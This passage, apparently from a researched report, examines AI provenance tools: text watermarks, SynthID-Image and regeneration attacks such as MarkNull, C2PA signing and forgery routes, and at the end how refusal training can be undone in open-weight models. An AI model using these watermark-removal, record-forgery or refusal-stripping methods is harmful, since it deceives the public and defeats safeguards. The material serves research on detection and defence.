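In an extreme case of the theorem, the perturbation oracle discards the marked text and has a rival model answer the prompt from scratch. The result doesn't depend on the starting text, so the walk mixes after a single accepted step. The attacker can't get stuck in an isolated group of acceptable texts, and needs one judgment of quality instead of hundreds. The practical objections to the theorem are therefore strongest when the attacker has weak tools, and much weaker when the attacker's model is as capable as the watermarked one.

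Watermarks still offer some protection when the attacker wants something specific from the marked text, such as a particular argument or a scene that the rival model couldn't have written. A fresh answer won't contain it, so the attacker has to reword the original. Rewording should remove a mark that depends on wording, but a mark hidden in the content might survive. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the attacker can remove such a mark and keep the content, because the random walk can change the content.

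### Watermarks that provably survive editing

Cryptographers have also proved positive results about watermarks. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir introduced the idea of an undetectable watermark. Without the key, no feasible computation can distinguish marked text from the model's ordinary output, even after many queries. The watermark therefore can't make the text worse by any measure that a computer could feasibly calculate, because that measure would reveal it.

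*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) showed how to make such a watermark survive editing. An error-correcting code gives a string of symbols enough structure for a receiver to recognise it after some of the symbols have changed. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the key can detect this structure, and to anyone else the strings look like coin flips. To watermark text, the developer has the model use a fresh string from the code, instead of random numbers, to choose its words.

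Suppose the model writes only 0s and 1s, and gives 1 a probability of 30% at every position. Where the code string has a 1, the software writes a 1 with probability 60%, and where the string has a 0, it always writes a 0. Because the code string looks like coin flips, the model still appears to write 1s 30% of the time. But the text now agrees with the code string at 80% of positions, so the detector can treat the text as a damaged copy of the string.

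The hidden structure in Christ and Gunn's codes consists of parity checks, secret groups of positions where the number of 1s is usually even. Suppose each group has three positions, and every group in the original code string has an even number of 1s. If 20% of the positions in the text differ from that string, about 61% of the groups will still have an even number, compared with 50% in unmarked text. If the groups behave independently, a detector needs about 190 of them to find a difference of three standard deviations. If someone then flips a random fifth of the text's symbols, the figure falls to about 52%. The watermark is still detectable, but the detector needs about 4,100 groups and therefore a much longer text.

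Christ and Gunn proved that their watermark survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below 50%, or random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%, if the text is long enough. The proof that nobody can detect it without the key relies on assumptions such as the difficulty of "learning parity with noise", which means finding hidden even-or-odd rules from examples that contain errors.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) extends the protection to errors chosen by an attacker who has seen the marked output, as long as the error rate stays below a limit. It also explains why any robust, undetectable watermark needs a code of this kind. If a user asked the watermarked model for a random sequence of the words "apple" and "orange", the result would look random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key could recognise it even after some errors. These are the properties of a pseudorandom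 code.

Such codes are hard to build on secure foundations. A simple version works if the error rate shrinks as the text grows. The software fills each block with a random string followed by a version of that string scrambled with the key, and the detector looks for a block where the two parts still match. The blocks have to be long, because short random strings would soon repeat and reveal the pattern. But at a constant error rate, long blocks rarely stay intact. If 10% of the bits change, a 100-bit block has about a 0.003% chance of having no errors.

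In *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) proved that pseudorandom codes that survive a constant error rate can't be built using only general-purpose cryptographic tools, such as hash functions or public-key encryption, as interchangeable parts. Such codes may still be possible, but their security has to come from more specific mathematical assumptions. In 2025 every known code of this kind either relied on an ad hoc assumption or was open to attacks that could tell its strings from random ones much faster than by brute force. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) still cites a strong form of the learning-parity assumption as the basis for these codes. If that assumption failed, people without the key might be able to recognise marked text.

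None of these results contradicts the impossibility theorem, because they concern weak watermarks. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), which uses the same kind of code, defines robustness only against a stated source of errors, and a random walk isn't limited to those errors. Once the walk has mixed, a text of 0s and 1s agrees with the code string only as often as an unrelated text would. If the 0s and 1s are evenly balanced, this is an error rate of one half, which is where Christ and Gunn's guarantee ends. Undetectability doesn't stop the attack either, because the attacker doesn't need to know whether the text is watermarked. Unigram was proven to survive a limited number of edits, and Zhang and colleagues removed the watermark by making more edits than the proof covered.

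## SynthID-Image and the regeneration of images

SynthID-Image is the invisible watermark that Google adds to the pictures its AI models generate. Google's tools had produced more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to PPC Land, and OpenAI and Nvidia were adopting the watermark for their own output. One pass through another image generator can change nearly every pixel and still leave the picture looking much the same, so an attacker rarely needs a long random walk like the impossibility theorem's to remove an image watermark.

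### Where the mark goes

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise, and a neural network removes a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. To save computation, many generators work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open-weight generator, represents a picture's 786,432 colour values with a latent of 16,384 numbers. Software can also run the process approximately backwards to estimate the noise a finished picture started from.

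*MARKNULL* (Cao, Li et al., 2026) sorts image watermarks by the stage at which the mark is added to a generated image. SynthID-Image adds it after the generator has finished. One neural network, the encoder, slightly changes the pixels, and another, the decoder, checks for those changes. Gowal and colleagues trained the pair to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones while limiting how much the encoder could alter a picture. During training, software also randomly cropped, compressed or recoloured the pictures so that the networks would learn a signal that survives such edits. Google chose this design so that a single mark could serve all its present and future generators.

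Stable Signature, a watermark from other researchers, is built into the generator's weights by fine-tuning the part of the model that produces the pixels, so every picture comes out marked. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading hide a pattern in the starting noise, and their detectors run the diffusion backwards to look for it. PRC, another watermark, uses a pseudorandom code to set the sign of each value in the starting noise. A mark in the starting noise helps determine the picture's whole composition, whereas SynthID-Image adds a faint signal to a picture that already exists.

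### Why rebuilding a picture removes a faint signal

In a regeneration attack, a second model rebuilds the watermarked picture from its content. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao et al., 2024) explains why this works. The attacker adds noise to the picture and has a diffusion model remove it. The model has learnt what pictures look like, so it can restore visible content such as a dog catching a frisbee, but its training doesn't lead it to restore a hidden signal that resembles noise.

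Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning*, apply the same reasoning to image editing with diffusion models. The noise step turns the latent z into

z′ = √a × z + √(1 − a) × noise

where a is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. Suppose the marked and unmarked versions of a picture are a distance of 2 apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If a is 0.5, the best possible test can still tell which version went in 84% of the time. If a is 0.1, this falls to 63%, and if a is 0.02, to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Having the secret key doesn't help, because these figures already allow for a detector that knows both versions exactly. The later steps can't help either, because they start from the noisy version and can't recover information that it no longer contains.

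The noise also hides fine details of the picture, and the second model replaces them with plausible made-up ones. An attacker who adds more noise is therefore more likely to remove the mark but gets a less faithful copy. The changes may not matter in a landscape, but they could in small print or a recognisable face.

The argument applies only to watermarks that slightly change a given picture. Changing the starting noise can produce a different picture, and a moderate amount of added noise won't hide a difference that large. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the detector still read 99.7% of Gaussian Shading's hidden bits correctly after simple diffusion regeneration, but only 48.8% of Stable Signature's. However, it also read 99.8% of the bits of SleeperMark, which, like Stable Signature, is built into the model's weights, so the attack evidently added too little noise to hide every watermark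 of that kind.

Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary creative edits can remove a watermark by accident, since many editing tools also add noise and rebuild the picture. They label all their experimental figures hypothetical, so their paper supports the reasoning but adds no measurements.

### MarkNull

Cao and colleagues designed MarkNull to attack all these watermarks, including those in the starting noise. It uses a public diffusion model to estimate the marked picture's starting noise, then adjusts the latent until the latent is statistically unrelated to that noise, while keeping the visible picture close to the original. Compressing and decompressing the picture also discards much of any faint signal in the pixels.

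The test covered nine watermarks, with 100 images for each. For the eight that carry a string of bits, the average share of bits the detector read correctly fell from 99.81% to 53.14%. The ninth, Tree-Ring, carries no bits, and its detection rate fell from 100% to 43% at a false positive rate of 1%.

The 53.14% average makes the attack look slightly more thorough than it was. For Gaussian Shading and SleeperMark, the figure fell to about 42%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the attack partly inverted the bits and a developer could flip them back. The average distance from 50%, in either direction, is about 7 points, not 3. VINE kept 64.9% of its bits on average, and its detector needs only about 62% to report a watermark at a 1% false positive rate, so many of its watermarks were probably still detectable.

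Cao and colleagues also attacked SynthID-Image, using 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator. They ran MarkNull, its faster version MarkNull-A, and seven older attacks. One was UnMarker, a 2025 attack from the University of Waterloo that distorts unusual patterns in how brightness varies across a picture.

| Attack | Pictures in which Gemini no longer found the mark | Quality score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
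| Compressing and rebuilding, with no added noise | 0 of 20 | 4.07 |
| Simple diffusion regeneration | 20 of 20 | 3.66 |
| UnMarker | 20 of 20 | 2.86 |
| Four other attacks | 20 of 20 each | 1.21–3.45 |
| MarkNull | 20 of 20 | 3.87 |
| MarkNull-A | 20 of 20 | 3.70 |

Simple diffusion regeneration, a 2024 method, removed the mark as well as MarkNull did and nearly matched it on image quality. SynthID-Image therefore seems vulnerable to regeneration in general, rather than to something specific to MarkNull.

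The quality scores only rank the attacks against each other, because each of the five automatic measures they combine is scaled between the worst and best attack in the comparison. Gowal and colleagues found little correlation between such measures and human ratings of watermarked pictures. A milder version of MarkNull also removed every SynthID mark, but it still changed the pixels by about 5% of the full brightness range. People may well not notice this in most pictures, but human raters would be a better test.

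Twenty pictures is also a small sample. If the true success rate were 86%, the attack would still succeed on all 20 about 5% of the time. Cao and colleagues had no direct access to the detector, so they checked the pictures through Google's chatbot Gemini, which has given unreliable answers about SynthID. When The Intercept (2026) asked it three times about a doctored photograph posted by the White House, Gemini answered first that the photograph showed signs of Google's AI, then that it was authentic, and then that Google's AI had not made it. Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini could fail to detect the watermark in a video if the user had checked an unmarked image earlier in the same chat.

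Gemini found the mark in all 20 pictures from the failed attack in the first row, so it wasn't missing marks throughout the experiment. Some of the "not found" answers in the other results could still be false, especially if several pictures shared a chat.

UnMarker's record is less consistent. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that it worked more than 50% of the time on different AI models, including those using SynthID and Stable Signature. In Cao and colleagues' tests, it removed every SynthID mark but left 93% of Stable Signature's bits readable. Differences in the images, the attack's settings or the definition of success could explain the gap, and these results don't establish how well UnMarker works in general.

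### Whether the attacker needs an equal model

The attacks that use a second model don't need one as capable as the generator that made the picture. MarkNull attacked Imagen 3's pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older and weaker open-weight model. As with rewording a text, the weaker model only had to reproduce what was already there. UnMarker doesn't use a second image generator.

A more capable model did not remove marks more thoroughly. Cao and colleagues repeated their attack on three other watermarks with FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator. The detectors' bit accuracy ended up 3 to 7 percentage points away from 50%, the level expected from guessing, compared with 1 to 8 points with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

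A model does seem to need some minimum capability to remove the SynthID-Image watermark. Compressing and rebuilding the pictures without added noise removed none of the marks, and Gowal and colleagues say they deliberately made the watermark robust to weak regeneration of this kind. The minimum therefore appears to lie between a simple compression model and an early diffusion model. Above it, a better model probably helps mainly with the quality of the copy, for instance by rebuilding hands and lettering without obvious mistakes.

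Cao and colleagues offer a proof that an attack developed on one model transfers to another, but it assumes that both models use the same kind of latent and the same noise schedule. They did not know what Imagen 3 uses for either, so their result on SynthID-Image depends on the 20 pictures rather than the proof.

### What Google built the mark to survive

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of the watermark that Google supplies to partners. They applied 30 ordinary edits, such as cropping, rotation, compression, filters and added text, to 10,000 photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of the edits varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The best competing watermark scored 90.62% and 83.37%. None of the 30 edits regenerated the picture with a diffusion model, so these results are compatible with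 MarkNull's.

Google's threat model includes regeneration by diffusion models, along with forged marks and attempts to copy the detector. Making the watermark more robust would have required a more visible mark or worse performance elsewhere. Google relies mainly on making attacks too expensive at scale for people without access to the watermarking networks. But MarkNull-A takes half a second per picture on a data-centre chip, so attacks at scale may already be cheap.

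Google can improve the decoder at any time, and the new version will work on pictures already in circulation, but Google can't change the marks in those pictures. A decoder trained on regenerated pictures might find some signal the current one misses, but not where the added noise has destroyed the information.

Later evidence from ordinary use supports Google's results. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark exposed a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell in July 2026, even though people had taken screenshots of it and shared it across several platforms. Whoever made the hoax had apparently not run it through another generator.

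Tom Goldstein, one of the inventors of Tree-Ring, thinks this kind of success is enough to justify watermarks. In TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, he accepts that sophisticated people will always evade detection but defends watermarking as a way to catch cruder fakes. Soheil Feizi, whose research broke several watermarks, doubts in the same article that they are a good use of companies' resources. The McConnell case favours Goldstein's view, though it can't show how many hoaxes escaped detection because their makers had removed the mark.

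### The reverse-engineering dispute

In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID and said he or she could remove its marks from pictures or insert them into other works. Weatherbed (2026) reported Google's denial in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, an article for The Verge. Weatherbed's own verdict was "Kind of, but not really."

The claim matters more for forgery than for removal, because regeneration already removes watermarks without any knowledge of how SynthID works. Someone who could insert a convincing watermark could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. Google tried to prevent this by making the watermark depend on the image, so that one copied from another image shouldn't work. Gowal and colleagues also suggest accepting a watermark as genuine only if the image matches a fingerprint in Google's records, a check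 that even a forger who had worked out the watermark perfectly would fail.

### Restricting the detector

When Gowal and colleagues described the system in 2025, only trusted testers could use its detector. That November, Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that everyone could check images in the app. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, users must sign in and upload one file at a time. Google has since previewed a detection service that other companies' software can query, with Snap and Canva among the testers.

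As with text, limiting access to the detector only helps against attackers who need its answers, for instance to train a copy to practise on. MarkNull doesn't use the detector during an attack, so closing access would have left marked pictures just as vulnerable to it. Closing access would also have kept the public from checking hoaxes, and people had already used the check in Gemini 50 million times by May 2026.

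An attacker who can query a watermark detector may learn secrets that help remove the watermark. The PRC watermark is undetectable without the key, but an attacker can estimate the starting noise and flip the signs of the values nearest zero, which takes only a small change. An earlier defence used a secret rotation of the starting noise to hide which changes would flip signs. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) showed that an attacker can recover the rotation from the detector's yes-or-no answers to a large batch of altered samples.

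They used 16,384² queries (about 268 million) for Stable Diffusion 2.1, more than five times as many as the checks all users had made in Gemini by May 2026. Needing so many queries is a major obstacle for now, but the rotation is permanent, so an attacker who recovered it once could use it against every later picture.

Lee and Chang's own scheme gives each picture a fresh secret. Half of the starting noise encodes a random number, and the other half carries bits derived from that number, scrambled by a one-time rotation that also depends on it. A permanent secret rotation then hides both halves. The detector undoes the permanent rotation, reads the number and uses it to check the scrambled bits. Lee and Chang set the error limits so that the scrambled half almost always fails first. The detector's answers therefore reveal almost nothing about the permanent secret, and learning about one picture's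 rotation doesn't help an attacker with the next picture.

They proved that no efficient attacker with this kind of access can do noticeably better than someone who adds random noise √2 times as large (about 41% larger). The factor of √2 allows for an attacker who works out which half of the noise to attack and puts the whole change there.

The proof assumes that the attacker sends all the queries in one batch, so none can depend on earlier answers. Lee and Chang acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could probably recover the permanent secret too, though this would still take a huge number of queries. The proof also limits how much the starting noise can change, not how much the visible picture can change. A rebuilt picture may look almost the same even though the detector recovers very different noise from it, and the theorem offers little protection if the change is large enough that random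 noise would also remove the mark.

In Lee and Chang's experiments, their mark survived an older regeneration attack at every strength they tried. They did not test it against MarkNull, which had reduced the PRC watermark's readable bits to 51%. Google also could not simply add the scheme to SynthID-Image, because it works only in the starting noise of a diffusion model. To use it, Google would have to give up a mark that works with any generator.

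### Looking for traces of the attack

Cao and colleagues propose a defence that works even if the watermark has been removed. The developer runs a suspicious picture backwards through a diffusion model and then rebuilds it. A picture straight from the generator should change little, while one that an attacker has altered tends to change more. This check caught more than 90% of attacks on SleeperMark with few false alarms, but it was less reliable elsewhere, especially against MarkNull-A.

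The test assumes that the attacker isn't trying to hide these traces. Gowal and colleagues are sceptical of such defences because researchers have repeatedly defeated methods for detecting and filtering adversarial attacks. An attacker with a better image model might also leave fewer traces, so equal capability could matter more for evading the test than for removing the mark.

Cao and colleagues also compared attacked pictures only with intact watermarked ones. The internet also contains ordinary photographs that people have retouched with AI tools, and many of these might show similar traces. Finding these traces could justify a closer look, but it wouldn't show that a picture had ever carried a watermark. Gu and colleagues suggest treating a missing mark as ambiguous when a picture shows signs of diffusion editing, which is probably the most this kind of evidence can support.

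Google's stored fingerprints may cope better with regeneration, because they describe the picture's content and an attacker usually wants to keep that.

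## C2PA, the signed record attached to a file

C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed record of origin and editing history to a picture, video, sound recording or document. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes the standard and calls the records Content Credentials. Unlike a watermark, a C2PA record is stored alongside the content, where anyone can read or delete it. Forging a record is difficult because signing one requires a private key, which a better image generator doesn't help anyone obtain.

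### How software builds the record

The current version of the specification is 2.4, according to imgkey, an unofficial guide to the standard. A camera or program that supports it creates a record, called a manifest, in five steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, called assertions, such as which device made it and what edits followed.
2. It computes a hash of the content and adds it as another assertion. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing any part of the file changes about half the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.
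3. It hashes the assertions and lists these hashes in a short document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but can't use that key to sign anything.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular signer, such as a camera maker.

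Anyone can generate a pair of keys in a second and write a certificate with Nikon's name on it, so a checking program also needs a list of certificate authorities to trust. C2PA keeps a trust list of approved authorities that every checking program must recognise, and organisations can add others for their own use.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification sets out the order of the checks. The program finds the newest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the authority has revoked the certificate. It then checks the assertions and the records of any earlier versions, and finally compares the content with its hash.

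### One photograph, from camera to website

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera signs a record containing its model, the time and the picture's hash. An editor then crops the picture in Photoshop. Cropping changes the hash, so the camera's record no longer matches the file. Photoshop adds a new record that lists the crop, contains the cropped version's hash and includes the camera's record as an "ingredient".

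If the newspaper publishes that file unaltered on its website, a reader can trace the picture back to the camera. But the reader has to trust Photoshop's record of the edit, since the file no longer contains the full original picture.

| What happens to the published file | What a checking program finds |
|---|---|
| A reader downloads it unchanged | A valid signature and a matching hash |
| Someone changes one pixel and leaves the record in place | A valid signature, but a hash that doesn't match the picture |
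| Someone takes a screenshot | A new file with no record |
| A social media platform deletes the metadata | The picture with no record |

The mismatch in the second row would look the same if someone had replaced a face instead of a pixel. Because even a small change causes a mismatch, platforms have a reason to delete records. They commonly shrink and recompress uploaded pictures, which changes the hash, so a genuine picture that kept its old record would look tampered with. To preserve the history, the platform would have to sign a new record for its own version, as Photoshop did.

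C2PA has a partial remedy that imgkey calls a "soft binding", which is a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's content that survives moderate changes. If the newspaper keeps a copy of the record online, a checking program can use the soft binding to find the record from a screenshot. But the match is approximate, and an attacker can break a soft binding that relies on a watermark by removing the watermark.

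Few good figures exist on how many records platforms delete. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. One video is too few to establish a rate. A platform might also keep a record without showing it, though this helps viewers little more than deleting it would.

### Removing a record and forging one

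Removing a C2PA record takes no AI model, so it doesn't matter whether an attacker has one of equal capability. Anthropic says a file from Claude can lose its record through format conversion, re-saving or screenshots, and people do all of these without meaning to remove anything.

To forge a record, an attacker needs either a private key whose certificate leads back to an approved authority, or a device that will sign something it shouldn't. Nikon's Z6III camera was such a device. Nikon added C2PA to it in August 2025, as part of a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could combine several exposures, including one from a camera without C2PA, and sign the result.

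PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Adam Horshack, who discovered the flaw, later obtained a valid signature for a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The hash also matched, so no cryptographic check could reveal that the camera had signed a picture it hadn't taken.

Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped more users from installing certificates. It then announced that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, but heise online's *Photo news* reported that some verification websites still accepted the forged pictures.

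A record with a trusted time-stamp can remain valid after its certificate expires or the authority revokes it. This is sensible if a thief steals a key in June, because the photographs signed in May are still good, but it is one reason revocation is awkward. Nikon's flaw was there from the start of the service, so no date separated genuine pictures from possible forgeries. The only safe course was to reject them all, which penalised photographers who had done nothing wrong.

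Phones have a similar weakness. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) presented an AI-generated picture with a record identifying it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The app has the highest security rating C2PA currently awards, but it relies on the phone to stop its owner from tampering with the app, and someone who takes complete control of the phone can defeat that protection. Google can patch software flaws, but it can't fix some hardware flaws in phones it has already sold.

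Buchanan says that, partly because of language models, people are finding ways to take control of these phones faster than Google can ship patches. A better image generator won't produce a valid signature, but a model that is good at finding software flaws may help an attacker get a phone to sign anything. Google can use such models too, and it has the source code, but it has to patch millions of phones before an attacker uses the flaw on one of them.

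An attacker can avoid all this by using a signing camera to photograph a fake picture on a high-quality display. The record will be accurate, since the camera did take that photograph at that time. Apple's own signing scheme, Reference Image, signs the data at the iPhone 18 Pro's image sensor and develops the picture on Apple's servers. Signing this early leaves less opportunity to substitute other data, but the light can still come from a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection. A depth measurement might expose a flat display, but the camera would have to measure depth reliably and sign the measurement too.

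### Certifying genuine recordings

A valid record supports a claim about where a file came from, while a missing one says very little. How little depends on how many genuine photographs have records. If fakes never have a valid camera record, finding no record multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by

1 / (1 − s × k)

where s is the share of genuine photographs that cameras sign, and k is the share of those records that survive until somebody checks. If cameras sign 5% of photographs and every record survives, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.05. If they sign 99%, the factor is 100. But if platforms then delete half the records, it falls to about 2.

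Developers can use C2PA to label AI output or to certify genuine recordings. Labels on AI output work only if whoever runs the generator cooperates, and a person who makes a fake with a rival open-weight model has no reason to attach one. Photographers who want people to believe them have a reason to certify their recordings. To pass off a fake as certified, a forger has to produce a valid signature, which is much harder than leaving out a label. This is a strong argument for certification when convincing fakes are easy to make.

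In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, an article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, Nobuyoshi Kodera (小寺, 2026) describes C2PA's role as shifting from exposing fakes to proving that real footage is authentic. One of the article's cases is Ukraine's public broadcaster. A broadcaster can buy suitable cameras and control its own website, so it benefits even if hardly anyone else adopts the standard.

The case is weaker for private individuals. A certificate identifies a signer, and a record that links several videos to one phone could endanger someone who films police violence. Microsoft is exploring ways to hide the signer's identity while keeping the record verifiable, and has released a prototype. Apple also promises anonymity, but developers object that it depends on Apple's own cloud service.

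Wide adoption would also hurt people who don't have signing devices. At 5% adoption, people have little reason to doubt an unsigned photograph, but at 99%, an honest witness with an old phone would face the same suspicion as a forger. Certification works best as a way for a source to earn trust, and it becomes unfair once people assume unsigned pictures are fake.

### What EU law asks for

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter the user's input, are exempt.

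The transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for marking output from systems already on the market. They also require visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts drew up a Code of Practice with practical steps for complying, which the Commission published on 10 June. The Code is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for demonstrating compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

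The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, asked providers to combine layers of marking, mainly signed metadata and an invisible watermark, on the view that no single technique is good enough. The layers make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A C2PA record can hold a detailed history but disappears in a screenshot, while a watermark survives the screenshot but usually conveys little more than which company's model was involved.

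Images from Google's Nano Banana Pro generator already carried the SynthID watermark when Google announced C2PA records for them in November 2025. But running such an image through another diffusion model can remove the watermark, and normally produces a new file without the record. Using both protects well against accidents and careless users, but adds almost nothing against an attacker who has a second image model.

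Files from Claude such as PNGs and JPEGs carry a C2PA record, but Anthropic doesn't describe any watermark in their pixels, so a screenshot of a chart made by Claude may well have no mark. As with the text watermark, the record shows only that Claude processed the file, so a genuine photograph could carry one if Claude converted it to another format.

Unlike the watermark detector, Anthropic's free tool for checking Claude records is open to everyone. Checking a signature requires no secret information, so Anthropic can allow unlimited checks without helping forgers.

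Microsoft evaluated signed records, watermarks and fingerprints in a February 2026 report led by its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. It concluded that none of them can reliably distinguish AI-generated from authentic media by itself, and that relying more heavily on any one could mislead the public, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026). The Decoder points out that new laws are nevertheless written as if such methods work. This criticism applies only partly to Article 50(2), which requires only what is technically feasible, but it is unclear how much that protects the public.

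### Whether AI can break the signature

C2PA depends on attackers being unable to work out a signer's private key. Nobody has proved that the mathematics protecting the key is secure, and AI models are now very good at mathematics.

C2PA's specification has allowed signatures based on elliptic curves (ES256, ES384, ES512 and Ed25519) and on RSA, an older method related to factoring large numbers. The sample record in imgkey uses ES256, which normally relies on a curve called P-256. The private key is a secret number d, and the public key is a point Q on the curve:

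Q = d × G

G is a fixed, public point, and the multiplication means adding G to itself d times using the curve's rule for addition. A phone can compute Q from d in a fraction of a second. The best published general method for recovering d from Q needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps per second.

If a better method needed only 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computer would finish in two weeks. The forger wouldn't have to steal anything, because the public key needed to start is in the certificate that comes with each signed file.

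AI has already been used to attack HAWK, a less established signature scheme and a candidate for a US standard. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) recounts an attack by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The model took two public keys that served as test challenges and, in a few hours on one server, recovered keys that can sign just as the originals can. Another team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. No deployed system used HAWK, so nobody could forge a real record this way.

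The discoveries of late 2026 are more relevant to C2PA. On 2 December, US security agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptographic systems now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*, The Record). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms.

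These weaknesses are unrelated to the four papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. Lattices are the basis of the main post-quantum standards, which governments want organisations to adopt because they should withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, explains that one paper describes a theoretical attack while the other three support the security of lattice systems. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. That confidence doesn't extend to ES256, which isn't one of those standards.

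On the same day as the warning, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice telling operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, including Ed25519 and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Cryptographers have tried to work out from this advice which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so leaving out Ed25519 doesn't necessarily mean it is insecure.

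The next day, Google's Chrome team gave some support to Valsorda's reading. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). That is very short notice for such a common algorithm. Google may know something it hasn't published or may just be following the NSA's advice. The change applies to websites, not to C2PA, which has its own trust list.

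On this evidence, C2PA signers would be wise to stop using ES256 and Ed25519 now. Larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits look adequate, but only as a stopgap. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that NIST plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved size after 2030.

Moving to post-quantum signatures shouldn't make files noticeably bigger. Signatures in the ML-DSA standard take up about 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for ES256, but a photograph may take up several megabytes. Upgrading cameras is harder, since some may keep their keys in chips that can't run a new algorithm. For old photographs, a time-stamp can prove that a signature existed before anyone could forge it, but only if the time-stamp's own signature is still secure. Archives could add new time-stamps with a post-quantum algorithm before the old ones stop being secure.

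Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are making their models less willing to help develop such attacks. This gives defenders time, but the two companies found the weaknesses separately, and both acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, so a rival model of equal capability could presumably find the weaknesses too. The companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

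Defenders can replace a weak signature algorithm with one based on different mathematics, and the old attack won't work on new records. The replacement needs the same scrutiny, though, since HAWK was itself designed to be post-quantum. Defenders have no similar remedy against the rewriting of watermarked text.

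## Refusal training in open-weight and hosted models

Refusal training is meant to stop a model from producing certain content. How easily someone can undo it depends mainly on whether they have the model's weights. With the weights, a person can remove the refusals cheaply and without a second strong model. An attacker who lacks them has to find prompts that get a hosted model to answer, and success then depends heavily on how capable the attacker's own model is.

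### How a model learns to refuse

A language model learns most of what it knows in the long first stage of training. Developers then fine-tune it to refuse harmful requests. In the simplest method, they train the model to imitate good refusals. In preference training, they take two answers to the same request, one that refuses and one that complies, and adjust the weights to make the refusal more likely than the other answer. Neither method requires the model to lose knowledge. A model that could explain lock-picking before fine-tuning can still explain it afterwards, but it is much more likely to begin its reply with a refusal.

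Each token depends on the ones before it, so changing the opening of an answer often changes the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) showed that standard safety training often mainly affects the first few tokens, so it does little to prevent a harmful answer that doesn't open with a refusal.

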